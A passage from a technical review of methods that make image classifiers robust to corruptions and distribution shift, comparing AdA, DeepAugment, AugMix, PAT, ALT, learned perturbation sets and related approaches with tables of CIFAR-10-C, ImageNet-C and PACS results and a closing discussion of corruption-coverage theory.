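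The smaller crops may also have made AdA look more useful than it would be at full size. Measured in plain error, nearly three quarters of its improvement over DeepAugment and AugMix comes from two corruptions, pixelation (from 64.2% to 36.3%) and JPEG compression (from 72.0% to 45.4%). The plain classifier's error on JPEG compression is only 55.9%, so DeepAugment and AugMix raised it considerably in this set-up. At full size, the same pair lowered the corruption error for JPEG compression from 77 to 61. Part of AdA's improvement therefore comes from repairing a fault that the full-size classifier didn't have. The remaining improvements are mostly between one and five points, and the errors on zoom blur, fog and brightness rise slightly. AdA may well help at full size too, but probably by less than seven points.

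### Does the search matter?

To measure what the search contributes, Calian and colleagues varied the number of steps while training with EDSR on CIFAR-10. With zero steps, the method adds only the random starting change, so it is a random augmentation with the same radius.

| Search steps | Error on clean images | Error on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random change only) | 8.99% | 28.35% |
| 2 | 7.87% | 17.91% |
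| 4 | 6.99% | 14.91% |
| 6 | 6.83% | 15.94% |
| 8 | 6.80% | 15.66% |
| 10 | 6.63% | 15.47% |

Random changes barely help at this radius, compared with the 29.37% error of plain training. Two search steps provide about four fifths of the total gain, and four steps do slightly better than ten. The differences among the last four rows are small and could be due to chance in training. Clean error keeps falling up to ten steps, but very little after four. Someone with limited compute could start with four steps, although this was a single experiment on tiny images.

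A search can coordinate small changes to the weights so that they add up to a large distortion, while random changes mostly cancel out. In a simplified network, 32 layers each multiply the signal by 1, and each factor can change by up to 1.5%. If the search raises every factor by the full 1.5%, the signal becomes $1.015^{32} \approx 1.61$ times as strong, a very visible distortion. If each factor instead rises or falls by 1.5% at random, the total typically changes by only 8% or 9%.

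Calian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training appears to be necessary for the most robust classifiers, and that "randomly sampling the parameter perturbations is not sufficient". The experiment supports this only for random changes within the same small radius, because DeepAugment also makes random changes and its error of 11.94% is lower than AdA's with any number of steps. DeepAugment combined with AugMix reaches 7.99% without any search.

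This is probably because DeepAugment makes far larger changes. In a layer with 64 filters of equal norm, setting one filter to zero changes the layer by 12.5% of its norm, more than eight times what AdA allows, and reversing a filter's sign changes it by 25%. A random change of that size can distort an image noticeably without any coordination.

About four fifths of DeepAugment's advantage over AdA comes from the three types of noise, on which its average error is 12.9%, compared with 26.8% for AdA. AdA is slightly better on brightness, elastic distortion and JPEG compression, and clearly better on pixelation (9.4% against 14.3%). Small, coordinated changes to EDSR's weights evidently don't make a classifier much more robust to noise. DeepAugment's changes to the activations may produce something closer to noise.

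More random samples can also substitute for a search. In the first version, Calian and colleagues lowered the error from 11.67% to 8.30% by making ten DeepAugment copies of every CIFAR-10 image instead of one. With AugMix added, ten copies and no search gave an error of 8.11%, while one copy with AdA gave 8.58%.

Testing random weight changes at several larger radii would help separate the effect of the search from the effect of the size of the change. If random changes at, say, ten times the radius matched AdA, the search would mainly be a way to get strong distortions from small changes. If they did worse, choosing distortions for the particular classifier would itself be useful.

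### How sensitive the method is to the radius

The radius ablation used the full combination of AdA, DeepAugment and AugMix on CIFAR-10.

| Perturbation radius | Error on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|
| 0.0075 | 7.99% |
| 0.01125 | 8.41% |
| 0.015 | 7.83% |
| 0.01875 | 8.06% |
| 0.0225 | 8.10% |

Calian and colleagues point out that the results hardly vary, which is reassuring for anyone who can't tune the radius. The error rises, falls and rises again as the radius grows, so the differences are probably mostly due to chance in training. If so, the 7.83% is partly luck. None of the other four radii beats the 7.99% that DeepAugment and AugMix reach without AdA.

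The experiment also provides little evidence of how sensitive AdA alone is to the radius. DeepAugment and AugMix supply most of the robustness in this combination, so a poorly chosen radius would have a limited effect. The radius should matter more when AdA is the only augmentation, and more still with a network like CAE, whose outputs on CIFAR-10 vary much more in quality than EDSR's.

### Resistance to pixel attacks

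AdA never changes pixels directly, but it makes classifiers more resistant to attacks that do. The first version of the paper reports the share of CIFAR-10 images that each classifier still labels correctly when an attacker can change every pixel value by a small amount.

| Training | Up to 1/255 | Up to 2/255 | Up to 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 24.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| AugMix | 28.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
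| DeepAugment | 55.2% | 14.4% | 0.3% |
| AdA (EDSR) | 77.8% | 44.4% | 5.9% |
| AdA + AugMix | 68.3% | 26.5% | 1.0% |
| AdA + AugMix + ten DeepAugment copies | 77.7% | 50.0% | 13.9% |

The search has its clearest advantage over DeepAugment against adversarial attacks on the input. Calian and colleagues suggest that small changes to the weights and biases of a corruption network's early layers have much the same effect as small changes to the input. If so, part of AdA works like a mild form of ordinary adversarial training. But the protection almost disappears once the attacker can change values by 4/255. Adding AugMix to AdA makes the classifier less resistant to these attacks but more robust to corruptions.

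A different kind of attack limits the $\ell_2$ norm of the change to the image, which is the square root of the summed squares. Calian and colleagues write that classifiers trained with AugMix or DeepAugment have almost no resistance to such attacks on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. This is correct for CIFAR-10, where both classifiers label fewer than 1% of the images correctly in the first version with one DeepAugment copy. It is not correct for ImageNet, where their tables show that, with a limit of 0.5, the AugMix classifier still labels about 13% of the images correctly and the DeepAugment classifier about 18%.

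The tables are more believable than the text, because the same limit on total change is much stricter for a large image. Spread evenly, a total change of 0.5 is about 2.3/255 per pixel value on a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.3/255 on a 224-pixel ImageNet image. The plain ImageNet classifier already gets about 15% right. AugMix adds nothing to that, and DeepAugment adds about three points. In the first version, AdA with EDSR and CAE reaches 36.6% when combined with AugMix and DeepAugment.

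### Perceptual Adversarial Training

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) introduced Perceptual Adversarial Training (PAT), a closely related method that limits how different the image looks instead of how much the weights change. Like ordinary adversarial training, PAT searches for pixel changes that fool the classifier, but it limits them with LPIPS, which compares two images by the activations they produce in a neural network. Two images that people find similar should have a small LPIPS distance, even if many of their pixels differ.

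Limiting the LPIPS distance makes the search harder. When a changed image exceeds the limit, the program has to find a nearby image within it, and no simple formula gives one. AdA limits the changes to the network's weights instead, so it only has to multiply each layer's change by a number to bring it within the limit. But a limit on weights does little to control how the image will look, so AdA also needs the SSIM safeguard.

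Laidlaw and colleagues designed PAT to resist kinds of attack that the classifier had not trained on. They claim it is the first adversarial training method they know of that does so without refusing to label some images. Common corruptions are a different problem, and Calian and colleagues compared the methods on them using CIFAR-10-C, with raw corruption errors obtained from Laidlaw and colleagues. The comparison includes two versions of PAT, one that measures LPIPS with the classifier being trained and one that uses a separate AlexNet.

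| Training | Error on clean images | Error on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, from the PAT experiments | 5.20% | 25.80% |
| PAT, distance from the classifier itself | 17.60% | 23.54% |
| PAT, distance from AlexNet | 28.40% | 34.25% |
| AdA (EDSR) | 6.63% | 15.47% |
| AdA + DeepAugment + AugMix | 5.07% | 7.83% |

AdA is clearly a better choice than PAT against corruptions. The better version of PAT lowers the error on corrupted images by only two points and more than triples the error on clean ones. It cuts the error on Gaussian noise from 54.0% to 22.5%, but raises it from 10.5% to 33.5% on fog and from 16.0% to 38.8% on contrast.

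The order reverses under deliberate attacks, where PAT does better than AdA. The best PAT classifier labels 28.7% of images correctly when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The best AdA combination gets 13.9% when the limit is half that. Under an $\ell_2$ attack with a limit of 1, PAT gets 33.3% and AdA gets 1.0%.

Searching over pixels can also help with corruptions. Calian and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with ordinary adversarial training under an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, and its error on CIFAR-10-C was 17.42%, only two points above AdA's. The higher error comes from fog and contrast, where the model mislabels 33.9% and 44.8% of the images. On the other 13 corruptions it averages about 14%, compared with about 16% for AdA. Changing a network's weights can lower the contrast of a whole picture much more than a pixel search under a tight limit can.

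Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, developed a more efficient approximation of adversarial training with an LPIPS limit. Calian and colleagues report that it reached an error of 11.47% on CIFAR-10-C with a ResNet-18, a smaller network than their own. AdA alone had a higher error in both versions of their paper, although the two groups trained their classifiers differently. Kireev and colleagues also report that their gains add to those of AugMix and DeepAugment. Useful worst-case distortions can therefore be found without an image-to-image network, and PAT's weak results don't rule out perceptual limits in general.

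### Renditions and newly collected photographs

The first version of the paper also tests the ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-R and on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs meant to resemble the original test set. All figures are accuracies.

| Training, on 128-pixel crops | Clean ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 74.85% | 62.97% | 18.04% |
| AugMix | 74.24% | 62.19% | 19.22% |
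| DeepAugment | 72.27% | 60.50% | 21.67% |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 71.56% | 60.11% | 22.32% |
| AdA (EDSR) + AugMix | 74.28% | 61.58% | 23.65% |
| AdA (EDSR, CAE) + AugMix | 71.44% | 59.29% | 25.54% |
| AdA (EDSR, CAE) + DeepAugment + AugMix | 67.25% | 55.46% | 27.43% |

The ImageNet-R column is not comparable with the figures in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. An accuracy of 18.04% is an error of about 82%, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues report an error of 63.9% for a plain ResNet-50. The smaller crops are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because they lower the classifier's accuracy on clean photographs by only about one point. Calian and colleagues may have let the classifier choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of the 200 in the test set, which would make the task much harder.

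In the table, AdA with EDSR and AugMix is more accurate than DeepAugment with AugMix on renditions (ImageNet-R), and nearly three points more accurate on clean photographs. Adding more distortions raises accuracy on renditions further but lowers it on clean photographs. For a task that involves both photographs and drawings, AdA with EDSR and AugMix looks like the best compromise in the table, although DeepAugment with AugMix has a lower mCE on ImageNet-C (70.05 against 73.59).

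On ImageNet-V2, every augmented classifier does worse than the plain one, and the full combination scores 7.5 points lower. Calian and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between robustness to corruptions and robustness to natural shifts. A simpler reading is that the augmented classifiers became less accurate on photographs in general. The full combination starts from a lower accuracy on clean ImageNet, and its accuracy drops 11.8 points on ImageNet-V2, about the same as the plain classifier's drop of 11.9.

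The corresponding test for CIFAR-10 is CIFAR-10.1, a new set of 2,000 images. AdA with AugMix reaches 91.05% accuracy on it, against 89.65% for plain training. Adding one DeepAugment copy lowers the accuracy to 88.20%, and adding ten lowers it to 87.35%. A difference of one point is only 20 images and could easily be chance. The 3.7-point drop with ten copies is less likely to be chance, although the same ten copies also gave the lowest error on corrupted images. A developer whose images will mostly be ordinary, undamaged photographs is therefore better off without DeepAugment in the combination.

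## Training a separate network to produce the distortions

AdA perturbs a network trained for another purpose, such as super-resolution. A developer can instead train or steer a *generator*, a network that produces altered images that are hard for the classifier or resemble a known kind of change. In practice, these methods differ mainly in whether they need examples of the shift the classifier will face.

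| Method | What the method varies | Images needed from the expected shift |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially Learned Transformations (ALT) | the weights of a small network with a random starting point | none |
| Adversarial mixing (AdvMix) | part of the code from which a generative model builds a picture | no separate set, but the generative model must have learned the variation from its own training images |
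| Model-based robust training | the setting of a learned model of, say, snowfall | unlabeled images with and without the change |
| Learned perturbation sets | a code that describes one corruption | pairs that show the same picture before and after the change |

An early experiment suggests that a generator trained once and then fixed won't be enough. In *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (2017), Baluja and Fischer trained a network to alter images so that they fooled one classifier, with a penalty for straying too far from the original. The altered images generally did not fool other classifiers. Training the network against three classifiers at once worked much better, but most of its alterations still fooled only one of the classifiers it had not trained against. A classifier changes during training, so images that were hard for it at the start may soon be easy.

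### ALT: a new generator for every batch

Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Diversity with Adversarially Learned Transformations for Domain Generalization*, avoid this problem by starting again with a new generator for each batch of images. The generator is small, with four convolutional layers of 3×3 filters. One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw random weights $\phi$ for the generator $g$.
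2. Pass the images through the generator and the classifier, and change the generator's weights to raise the classifier's loss: $\phi \leftarrow \phi + \eta\,\nabla_\phi L\big(f_\theta(g_\phi(x)),\,y\big)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Do this ten times.
3. Train the classifier on the results, with a consistency term like AugMix's.

ALT starts from a random network, as RandConv does, and then searches over its weights, as AdA does. The search begins after a warm-up, which takes 400 of the 2,000 training steps on PACS. The delay makes sense because an untrained classifier provides little useful guidance for the search.

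The published settings contain no perturbation radius like AdA's, so two other limits probably keep the label correct. The search runs for only ten steps, which gives it little time to find an extreme distortion. The generator has four layers of 3×3 filters, so each output pixel depends only on a 9×9 patch of the input, and the generator can't move the object. It could still turn a grey bird and a grey branch into the same flat colour.

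Gokhale and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on one PACS style at a time and tested it on the other three. The figures are average accuracies on those three styles over five training runs.

| Training images | RandConv | AugMix | ALT | ALT + AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 49.8% | 46.2% | 54.3% | 55.1% |
| Paintings | 69.6% | 71.5% | 74.1% | 75.7% |
| Cartoons | 67.9% | 74.7% | 76.0% | 77.4% |
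| Sketches | 54.1% | 47.7% | 50.0% | 50.7% |

ALT does better than both older methods in three of the four cases, and adding AugMix helps a little more. The exception is training on sketches, where RandConv is four points ahead, mostly because it gets 52.2% of paintings right and ALT gets 39.7%. ALT is also more accurate than RandConv on the style it trained on (94.8% against 91.7% for cartoons).

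ALT's advantage is smaller on OfficeHome. Averaged over the four training styles, ALT reaches 59.2%, AugMix 58.4% and RandConv 54.7%. AugMix needs no generator and no search, so ALT's 0.8-point gain over it may not justify the extra work.

A deeper generator doesn't help much either. When Gokhale and colleagues varied the depth from two layers to six, average accuracy stayed between 63.4% and 64.4% on PACS and between 72.8% and 74.2% on digits. In separate experiments, Choi and colleagues reached 81.4% on digits by applying one random filter repeatedly, without any search, so ALT is probably not the best choice for that task.

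### Adversarial mixing: searching part of a picture's code

A generative model such as StyleGAN turns a list of numbers, the *latent code*, into a realistic picture. In StyleGAN's pictures of faces, the coarse part of the code controls features such as pose, while the fine part mainly controls the colour scheme. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, keep the part that determines the label and search over the rest. If $z_\parallel$ is the part to keep, $\tilde z_\perp$ the part to vary and $\mathrm{dec}$ the network that draws the picture, the classifier's weights should solve

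$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\tilde z_\perp} L\big(f_\theta(\mathrm{dec}(z_\parallel, \tilde z_\perp)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The search starts from a random $\tilde z_\perp$ and follows the gradient to a version of the face that the classifier is more likely to get wrong, for example one with make-up or a different skin tone. Projection keeps the code within the allowed set. This training reduced the error rate of a smile detector trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, by 21%.

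The label stays correct only if the split correctly separates the variations that affect it from those that don't. Changing the make-up on a face doesn't affect whether the person is smiling, but it would make the labels wrong for a classifier that detects lipstick. Gowal and colleagues concede that a suitable split is rarely available, partly because people may not know which variations should affect the label. AdA doesn't need this split, as Calian and colleagues point out, but it does need a limit on the weight changes.

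The method also requires a good generative model of the subject and a latent code for each training image. It can only recombine what the model has learned, so a StyleGAN trained on studio portraits will probably not produce a face under a street lamp. The method is not an obvious way to imitate noise or JPEG compression either, because StyleGAN learns to produce clean, realistic images.

### Model-based robust training: learning a change from unpaired images

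Suppose a developer has one set of road sign photographs taken in clear weather and another taken in snow. No simple formula turns one kind into the other, but an image translation network can learn the change without labels, even if no sign appears in both sets. The network separates a picture's content from its appearance, then redraws the same content with a different appearance.

In Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, the result is a "model of natural variation" $G(x,\delta)$, where $\delta$ sets the appearance, such as the amount and kind of snow. The classifier then trains on difficult settings:

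$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(f_\theta(G(x,\delta)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of allowed settings. Robey and colleagues propose three ways to use the model. One follows the gradient to a setting with a high loss, another tries several random settings and keeps the one with the highest loss, and the last trains on random settings.

Robey and colleagues tested the approach on twelve datasets, including house numbers, traffic signs and ImageNet, with changes such as snow, fog, frost and brightness. On parts of ImageNet-C, it raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points over other methods. That is the largest gain, and a classifier trained on synthetic snow should beat one that has not trained on snow at all. They also report better results than domain adaptation methods, which are a fairer comparison because they too use unlabeled images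 from the new conditions. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) includes the work as a chapter and repeats the general claim.

The examples of the shift don't always have to come from the developer's own task. Robey and colleagues also applied a model learned on one dataset to datasets it wasn't trained on, so a snow model learned from road signs might be useful for other outdoor pictures. They also chained two models to prepare a classifier for two changes at once. The quality of the translation network still limits the results. If the network also blurs the number on a speed limit sign, the label no longer fits the picture.

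### Learned perturbation sets: learning a change from pairs

Pairs of images contain more information because they show exactly what the change did to each picture. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, train a *conditional variational autoencoder* on such pairs. One half encodes the difference between the clean and corrupted images as a short code. The other half learns to rebuild the corrupted image from the clean image and the code. A penalty keeps the codes close to what a third network predicts from the clean image alone.

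After training, the developer can throw away the first half and supply new codes. The permitted distortions of an image $x$ are

$$S(x) = \{\, g(\mu(x) + \sigma(x)\,u,\; x) \;:\; \|u\|_2 \le \epsilon \,\},$$

where $g$ is the half that draws the corrupted image, $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ are the predicted centre and spread of the codes, and $\epsilon$ is the radius. Adversarial training then searches over $u$ in the same way that ordinary adversarial training searches over pixels.

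Wong and Kolter want the set to contain a close match for every real corrupted image, and they want a random draw from it to have a reasonable chance of resembling one. They prove that training the autoencoder well enough achieves both. But the proof doesn't limit how bad the worst image in the set can be, because a function can be small on average and still have a high, narrow peak. An adversarial search looks for such peaks, so the developer still has to inspect its results.

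For their main test, they trained the generator on 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, leaving out the three kinds of noise. They then trained a Wide ResNet in several ways and measured its accuracy. The "new corruptions" in the table are Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation changes. The last two columns give accuracy when an attacker searches the learned set for the worst corruption.

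| Training | Clean | 12 corruptions | New corruptions | Attack, radius 3.9 | Attack, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| AugMix | 92.0% | 68.8% | 82.9% | 34.4% | 16.8% |
| The corrupted images themselves | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random images from the generator | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Worst images from the generator | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

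Training on the generator's images works better than training on the corrupted images it learned from. This may be because the generator can also produce milder corruptions and blends, such as one between fog and blur. The AugMix row is less informative because Wong and Kolter could not reproduce AugMix's published results with its official code.

Training on random images from the generator works as well as training on the worst-case images found by search, except against adversarial attacks. A developer who doesn't expect attacks can therefore skip the search. In AdA, however, random weight changes within the usual radius barely helped. Random choices probably work better with the generator because its learned code already describes realistic, clearly visible corruptions, so even a random code gives a useful training image.

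The two generator rows correspond to errors of 9.5% and 9.7% on corrupted images. These figures are not comparable with the 7.83% that AdA reached on CIFAR-10-C together with DeepAugment and AugMix, because the generator learned from the same 12 types of corruption that appear in its test, whereas AdA had no examples of them. The generator's test also leaves out noise and uses only the highest severity. Results on the new corruptions are a better guide to unfamiliar shifts, although Gaussian blur is quite similar to the defocus blur in the training pairs.

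The method worked less well on real changes in lighting. Wong and Kolter used a dataset of about 1,000 scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions, to train a network that labels the material at each pixel. Accuracy was 37.2% after training under one fixed light, 45.2% with the real photographs under all the lights, and 41.5% with random images from the generator. The adversarial search raised accuracy under the strongest attack to 35.4%, from 27.1% with the real photographs, but ordinary accuracy was only 41.7%. It therefore makes sense to train directly on any collected pairs before testing whether a generator helps.

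The pairs may not be hard to collect. In a test on handwritten digits, a generator trained on one distorted copy of each digit matched rotations and shifts about as closely as one trained on an unlimited supply of copies. Two different distortions of the same picture also make a pair, so the clean original isn't essential. Wong and Kolter still recommend using the original where it exists because the learned set of distortions is then more accurate.

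### Diffusion models

A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise from images and can generate new ones from pure noise. Its control over the image could make it a powerful corruption network, but recent work uses it for somewhat different purposes.

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes a search similar to AdA's. The search adds random noise to a clean image, removes the noise in one step with a pretrained diffusion model, and passes the result to the classifier. It then uses the gradient to change the added noise so that the denoised image becomes harder to classify. The method is meant to prepare the classifier for a defence that denoises every image before classifying it, so the results don't show whether it would help with snow or blur. With large steps, the search produces badly distorted images, a problem that AdA's radius and SSIM check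 also address.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model to supply extra training images and to guide the features the classifier learns. Both additions made adversarial training more effective on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The goal is again resistance to tiny pixel changes, and the attack does not perturb the diffusion model.

Images from a diffusion model can also introduce a shift of their own. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests classifiers on such images, reports that Stable Diffusion images differ enough from ImageNet photographs to lower accuracy significantly, even without snow or another added change. The benchmark therefore uses a generator adapted to ImageNet and filters its output. A developer who trains on such images should do the same and include some generated images without the intended change as a control. Otherwise,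 an apparent gain in robustness to snow might only mean that the classifier has adapted to generated images.

### How generators fail

A generator can end up applying one effective distortion, such as a green cast, to every image. The classifier soon learns to ignore green casts but gains little other robustness. ALT reduces this risk by using fresh random weights for every batch, and a learned perturbation set does so by using random codes. Gokhale and colleagues present plots in which ALT's images are more widely spread than RandConv's, but reducing many dimensions to two can exaggerate distances. A contact sheet like the one for DeepAugment, made from one photograph with different random starts, is a more direct check. If the outputs differ far less from each other than from the original, the generator has probably collapsed.

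A search for high loss can also remove the object. In the lighting experiment, the search at the full radius began to cast dark shadows over objects. Wong and Kolter had set that radius to the size of the largest code among their validation pairs, so that the set would include every real example. This rule lets one unusual pair determine the limit for all images. A radius that covers, say, 75% of the pairs is safer for training but may exclude whole types of corruption. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 5 included all the defocus blur and JPEG compression but no fog, frost or snow.

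A second classifier that the search doesn't use can help find images in which the object has become unrecognisable. Baluja and Fischer's results suggest that many altered images fool only the classifier under attack, so an image that fools both is more likely to be ruined, and a person should check it. Automatically deleting all such images would also remove many of the most useful ones.

A generator may learn to add only faint pixel noise, especially if a penalty keeps its output close to the original, because a little well-placed noise is often enough to cause a misclassification. The training then amounts to ordinary adversarial training with more computation. Subtracting the clean image from the altered one and magnifying the difference makes the noise easy to see. Limiting the number of parameters that control the distortion usually helps. For example, a few filters applied across the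 whole image can't set each pixel separately.

Random noise is also hard for a generator to imitate. In Wong and Kolter's tests on digits, the generator's closest match to pixel noise had an error of at least 0.25, compared with 0.11 for rotations, shifts and changes of size. If a developer expects noisy images in use, adding noise directly to the training images is simpler.

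## Which shifts the distortions cover, and how to test it

DeepAugment makes a classifier better at recognising grainy photographs and cartoons but worse at sorting storefronts, although none of these appear in its training images. To predict which new shifts it will help with, a developer needs to know what its distortions have in common with the shifts where it works. The distortions may help because they depend on each image's content, because they discourage the classifier from relying on texture, or because they alter spatial frequencies that handcrafted transforms do not change. The frequency explanation has the best support so far, but it is incomplete.

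### Distortions that follow the image

The errors a disturbed network makes depend on what the picture shows. In the four-pixel example, negating the filter smoothed an edge but would have had no effect on a row of equal pixels. Errors at neighbouring pixels are also related, because a convolutional filter makes the same kind of error along every edge. Gaussian noise, by contrast, has the same statistics for every picture, and its value at one pixel gives no information about its value at the next. Many real corruptions resemble the network's errors in both respects. JPEG compression, for instance, damages a feathered wing more than a clear sky.

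DeepAugment's results on individual corruptions don't fit this argument for disturbed networks well. DeepAugment barely helps with zoom blur, which has both properties, yet its largest gains on ImageNet-C include Gaussian noise, which has neither.

To test which properties of DeepAugment's distortions improve robustness, researchers could subtract each clean photograph from its DeepAugment copy and add the difference to another photograph. This preserves the relations between neighbouring pixels in the difference but breaks its link with the image. Shuffling the pixels of the difference before adding it breaks both. If classifiers trained on each kind of image were as robust as one trained with DeepAugment, neither property would matter much.

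### Texture

*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. The study measured *shape bias* on images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among the answers that match either the shape or the texture, shape bias is the fraction that match the shape. The study also removed either the fine detail or the coarse structure from ImageNet photographs, and divided each classifier's accuracy on the filtered images by its accuracy on the clean ones.

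| Training | Shape bias | Coarse structure only | Fine detail only | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | Accuracy on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 41.1% | 39.7% |
| AugMix | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 50.8% | 46.2% |
| DeepAugment | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 54.4% | 48.4% |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 59.5% | 51.3% |
| PRIME | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 55.3% | 49.0% |
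| PixMix (180 epochs) | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 53.0% | 59.5% |
| Stylized images only | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 39.8% | 36.8% |

(PRIME draws random transforms from broad distributions, and PixMix blends photographs with other pictures, such as fractals. ImageNet-C-bar is a set of ten further corruptions, described below. The ImageNet-C figures here include four extra corruptions.)

DeepAugment nearly doubles the shape bias, so the classifier seems to rely less on texture. But a higher shape bias alone doesn't make a classifier robust. The classifier trained only on stylized images has by far the highest shape bias in the table and does slightly worse than the plain classifier on ImageNet-C. PixMix barely changes the shape bias, yet it has the best result on ImageNet-C-bar.

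Gavrikov and Keuper found that, among classifiers trained without adversarial training, shape bias correlated only with accuracy on renditions, sketches and stylized images, and only moderately. Reduced reliance on texture may therefore explain part of DeepAugment's gain on ImageNet-R, but probably not its gain on noise. Burgert and colleagues' objection to the cat-and-elephant pictures also applies to these shape-bias scores, so they are better for comparing classifiers than for judging how much any one classifier uses texture.

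### Spatial frequencies

*Spatial frequency* describes how quickly brightness changes across an image. A cloud consists mostly of low frequencies, and a finely striped shirt contains high ones. The plain classifier keeps only 1% of its accuracy when images contain nothing but fine detail. With DeepAugment it keeps 6%, and with both DeepAugment and AugMix it keeps 9%, which means it recognises about 7% of pictures that look almost blank to a person. DeepAugment also raises accuracy on coarse structure alone. A classifier that can use either range may be more robust because it can rely on one when noise or blur ruins the other, but this is an inference.

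Across the 48 classifiers, those better at using fine detail tended to be more accurate on every group of tests except adversarial attacks. Gavrikov and Keuper warn that the benefit levels off after a small initial increase, and that the classifiers may have learned accidental patterns in the dataset. PRIME scores higher than DeepAugment on use of fine detail, so an image-to-image network isn't necessary for the effect.

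Adding a single-frequency wave to test images is a more direct check. Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio did this for one frequency after another in *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap* and mapped the resulting errors. ResNet-18s trained with PRIME or with TrivialAugment, a simple random choice of handcrafted transforms, still had trouble with low and middle-high frequencies. The paper didn't test DeepAugment this way.

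However, *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) reports a related result for DeepAugment on a corruption called single-frequency noise. The plain classifier mislabeled 79.0% of the images, compared with 67.4% with AugMix and 50.9% with DeepAugment. AutoAugment, a set of handcrafted transforms that a program selected to raise clean accuracy, hardly helped, with an error rate of 78.8%. Disturbed networks evidently prepare a classifier for some frequency changes that AugMix and AutoAugment miss.

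But DeepAugment does not do well on every frequency measurement. Gavrikov and Keuper also added noise at different frequencies to grey, low-contrast images and estimated the width of the frequency range in which the noise disrupts recognition. A narrower range is closer to human vision. DeepAugment reduced the width only from 5.67 to 5.51, while AugMix reduced it to 4.74.

### The coverage condition

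None of these measurements predicts whether DeepAugment will help with a particular shift. In theory, it would certainly help under *corruption coverage*, the condition behind Calian and colleagues' argument for AdA. The full condition requires that the training distortions include every kind that occurs in use and that none of them change the correct label.

In symbols, let $\Phi$ be the set of all weight settings of the corruption network and $c_\phi(x)$ the image that setting $\phi$ makes from $x$. The corruptions met in use follow an unknown distribution $\alpha$ over these settings, and the training distortions follow a known distribution $\beta$. With $f^*$ for the classifier that is always right, the condition is

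$$\alpha(W)>0 \;\Rightarrow\; \beta(W)>0 \quad \text{for every } W\subset\Phi,$$

$$f^*(c_\phi(x)) = f^*(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and every } \phi \text{ in the support of } \beta .$$

Here $W$ is any group of settings, and the support of $\beta$ is, roughly, all the settings that training can draw. A kind of blur that occurs in 1% of photographs in deployment but never in training violates the first line, and a black rectangle labeled "lighthouse" violates the second.

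Under this condition, idealised versions of DeepAugment and AdA are both *consistent*, meaning that the error on corrupted images falls to zero as the number of training images grows. For DeepAugment, the always-right classifier makes no mistakes on the training distortions, so with unlimited data the best classifier makes none either, except on cases of zero probability. If it made mistakes on a group of corruptions with positive probability in use, that group would also have positive probability in training, and the training error would not be zero.

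AdA's worst-case loss can also reach zero, because no distortion changes the label. That loss is an upper bound on the model's loss in use.

The proof assumes that there are two classes, that the network is flexible enough to represent a classifier that is always right, and that optimisation is perfect. It also assumes unlimited data, which matters more for DeepAugment than for AdA. Suppose one kind of blur affects 20% of images in use but appears in only 0.1% of training distortions. Both methods satisfy the condition, but with a limited training set, DeepAugment's classifier may see very few examples of that blur. AdA doesn't depend on how often a distortion would come up at random, provided its search can find it.

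### When coverage is partial

Complete coverage is unrealistic, as Calian and colleagues acknowledge. Some photographs are already so ambiguous that even a slight distortion changes what they show. They therefore also consider a weaker condition. Set aside a share of at most $\gamma$ of the images, those closest to the border between two classes. Let $\Phi_1$ be a set of corruptions that the training distortions cover and that leave the labels of all the other images unchanged. With unlimited data, the share of mistakes in use is then at most

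$$\gamma + \big(1-\alpha(\Phi_1)\big).$$

If 2% of images are ambiguous and 90% of the corruptions encountered in use belong to $\Phi_1$, the limit is 0.02 + 0.10 = 12%. Counting more images as ambiguous raises the first term but may lower the second, because more corruptions are then harmless to the remaining images. For other loss functions, the limit is this sum times the largest possible loss.

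The limit counts every uncovered case as a mistake, so actual performance can be much better. For example, DeepAugment can't turn a photograph of a lighthouse into an embroidery, but it lowered the error on ImageNet-R's renditions by six points. Coverage is therefore sufficient for robustness in this idealised setting but not necessary, and augmentation may still improve performance on a shift that fails the test.

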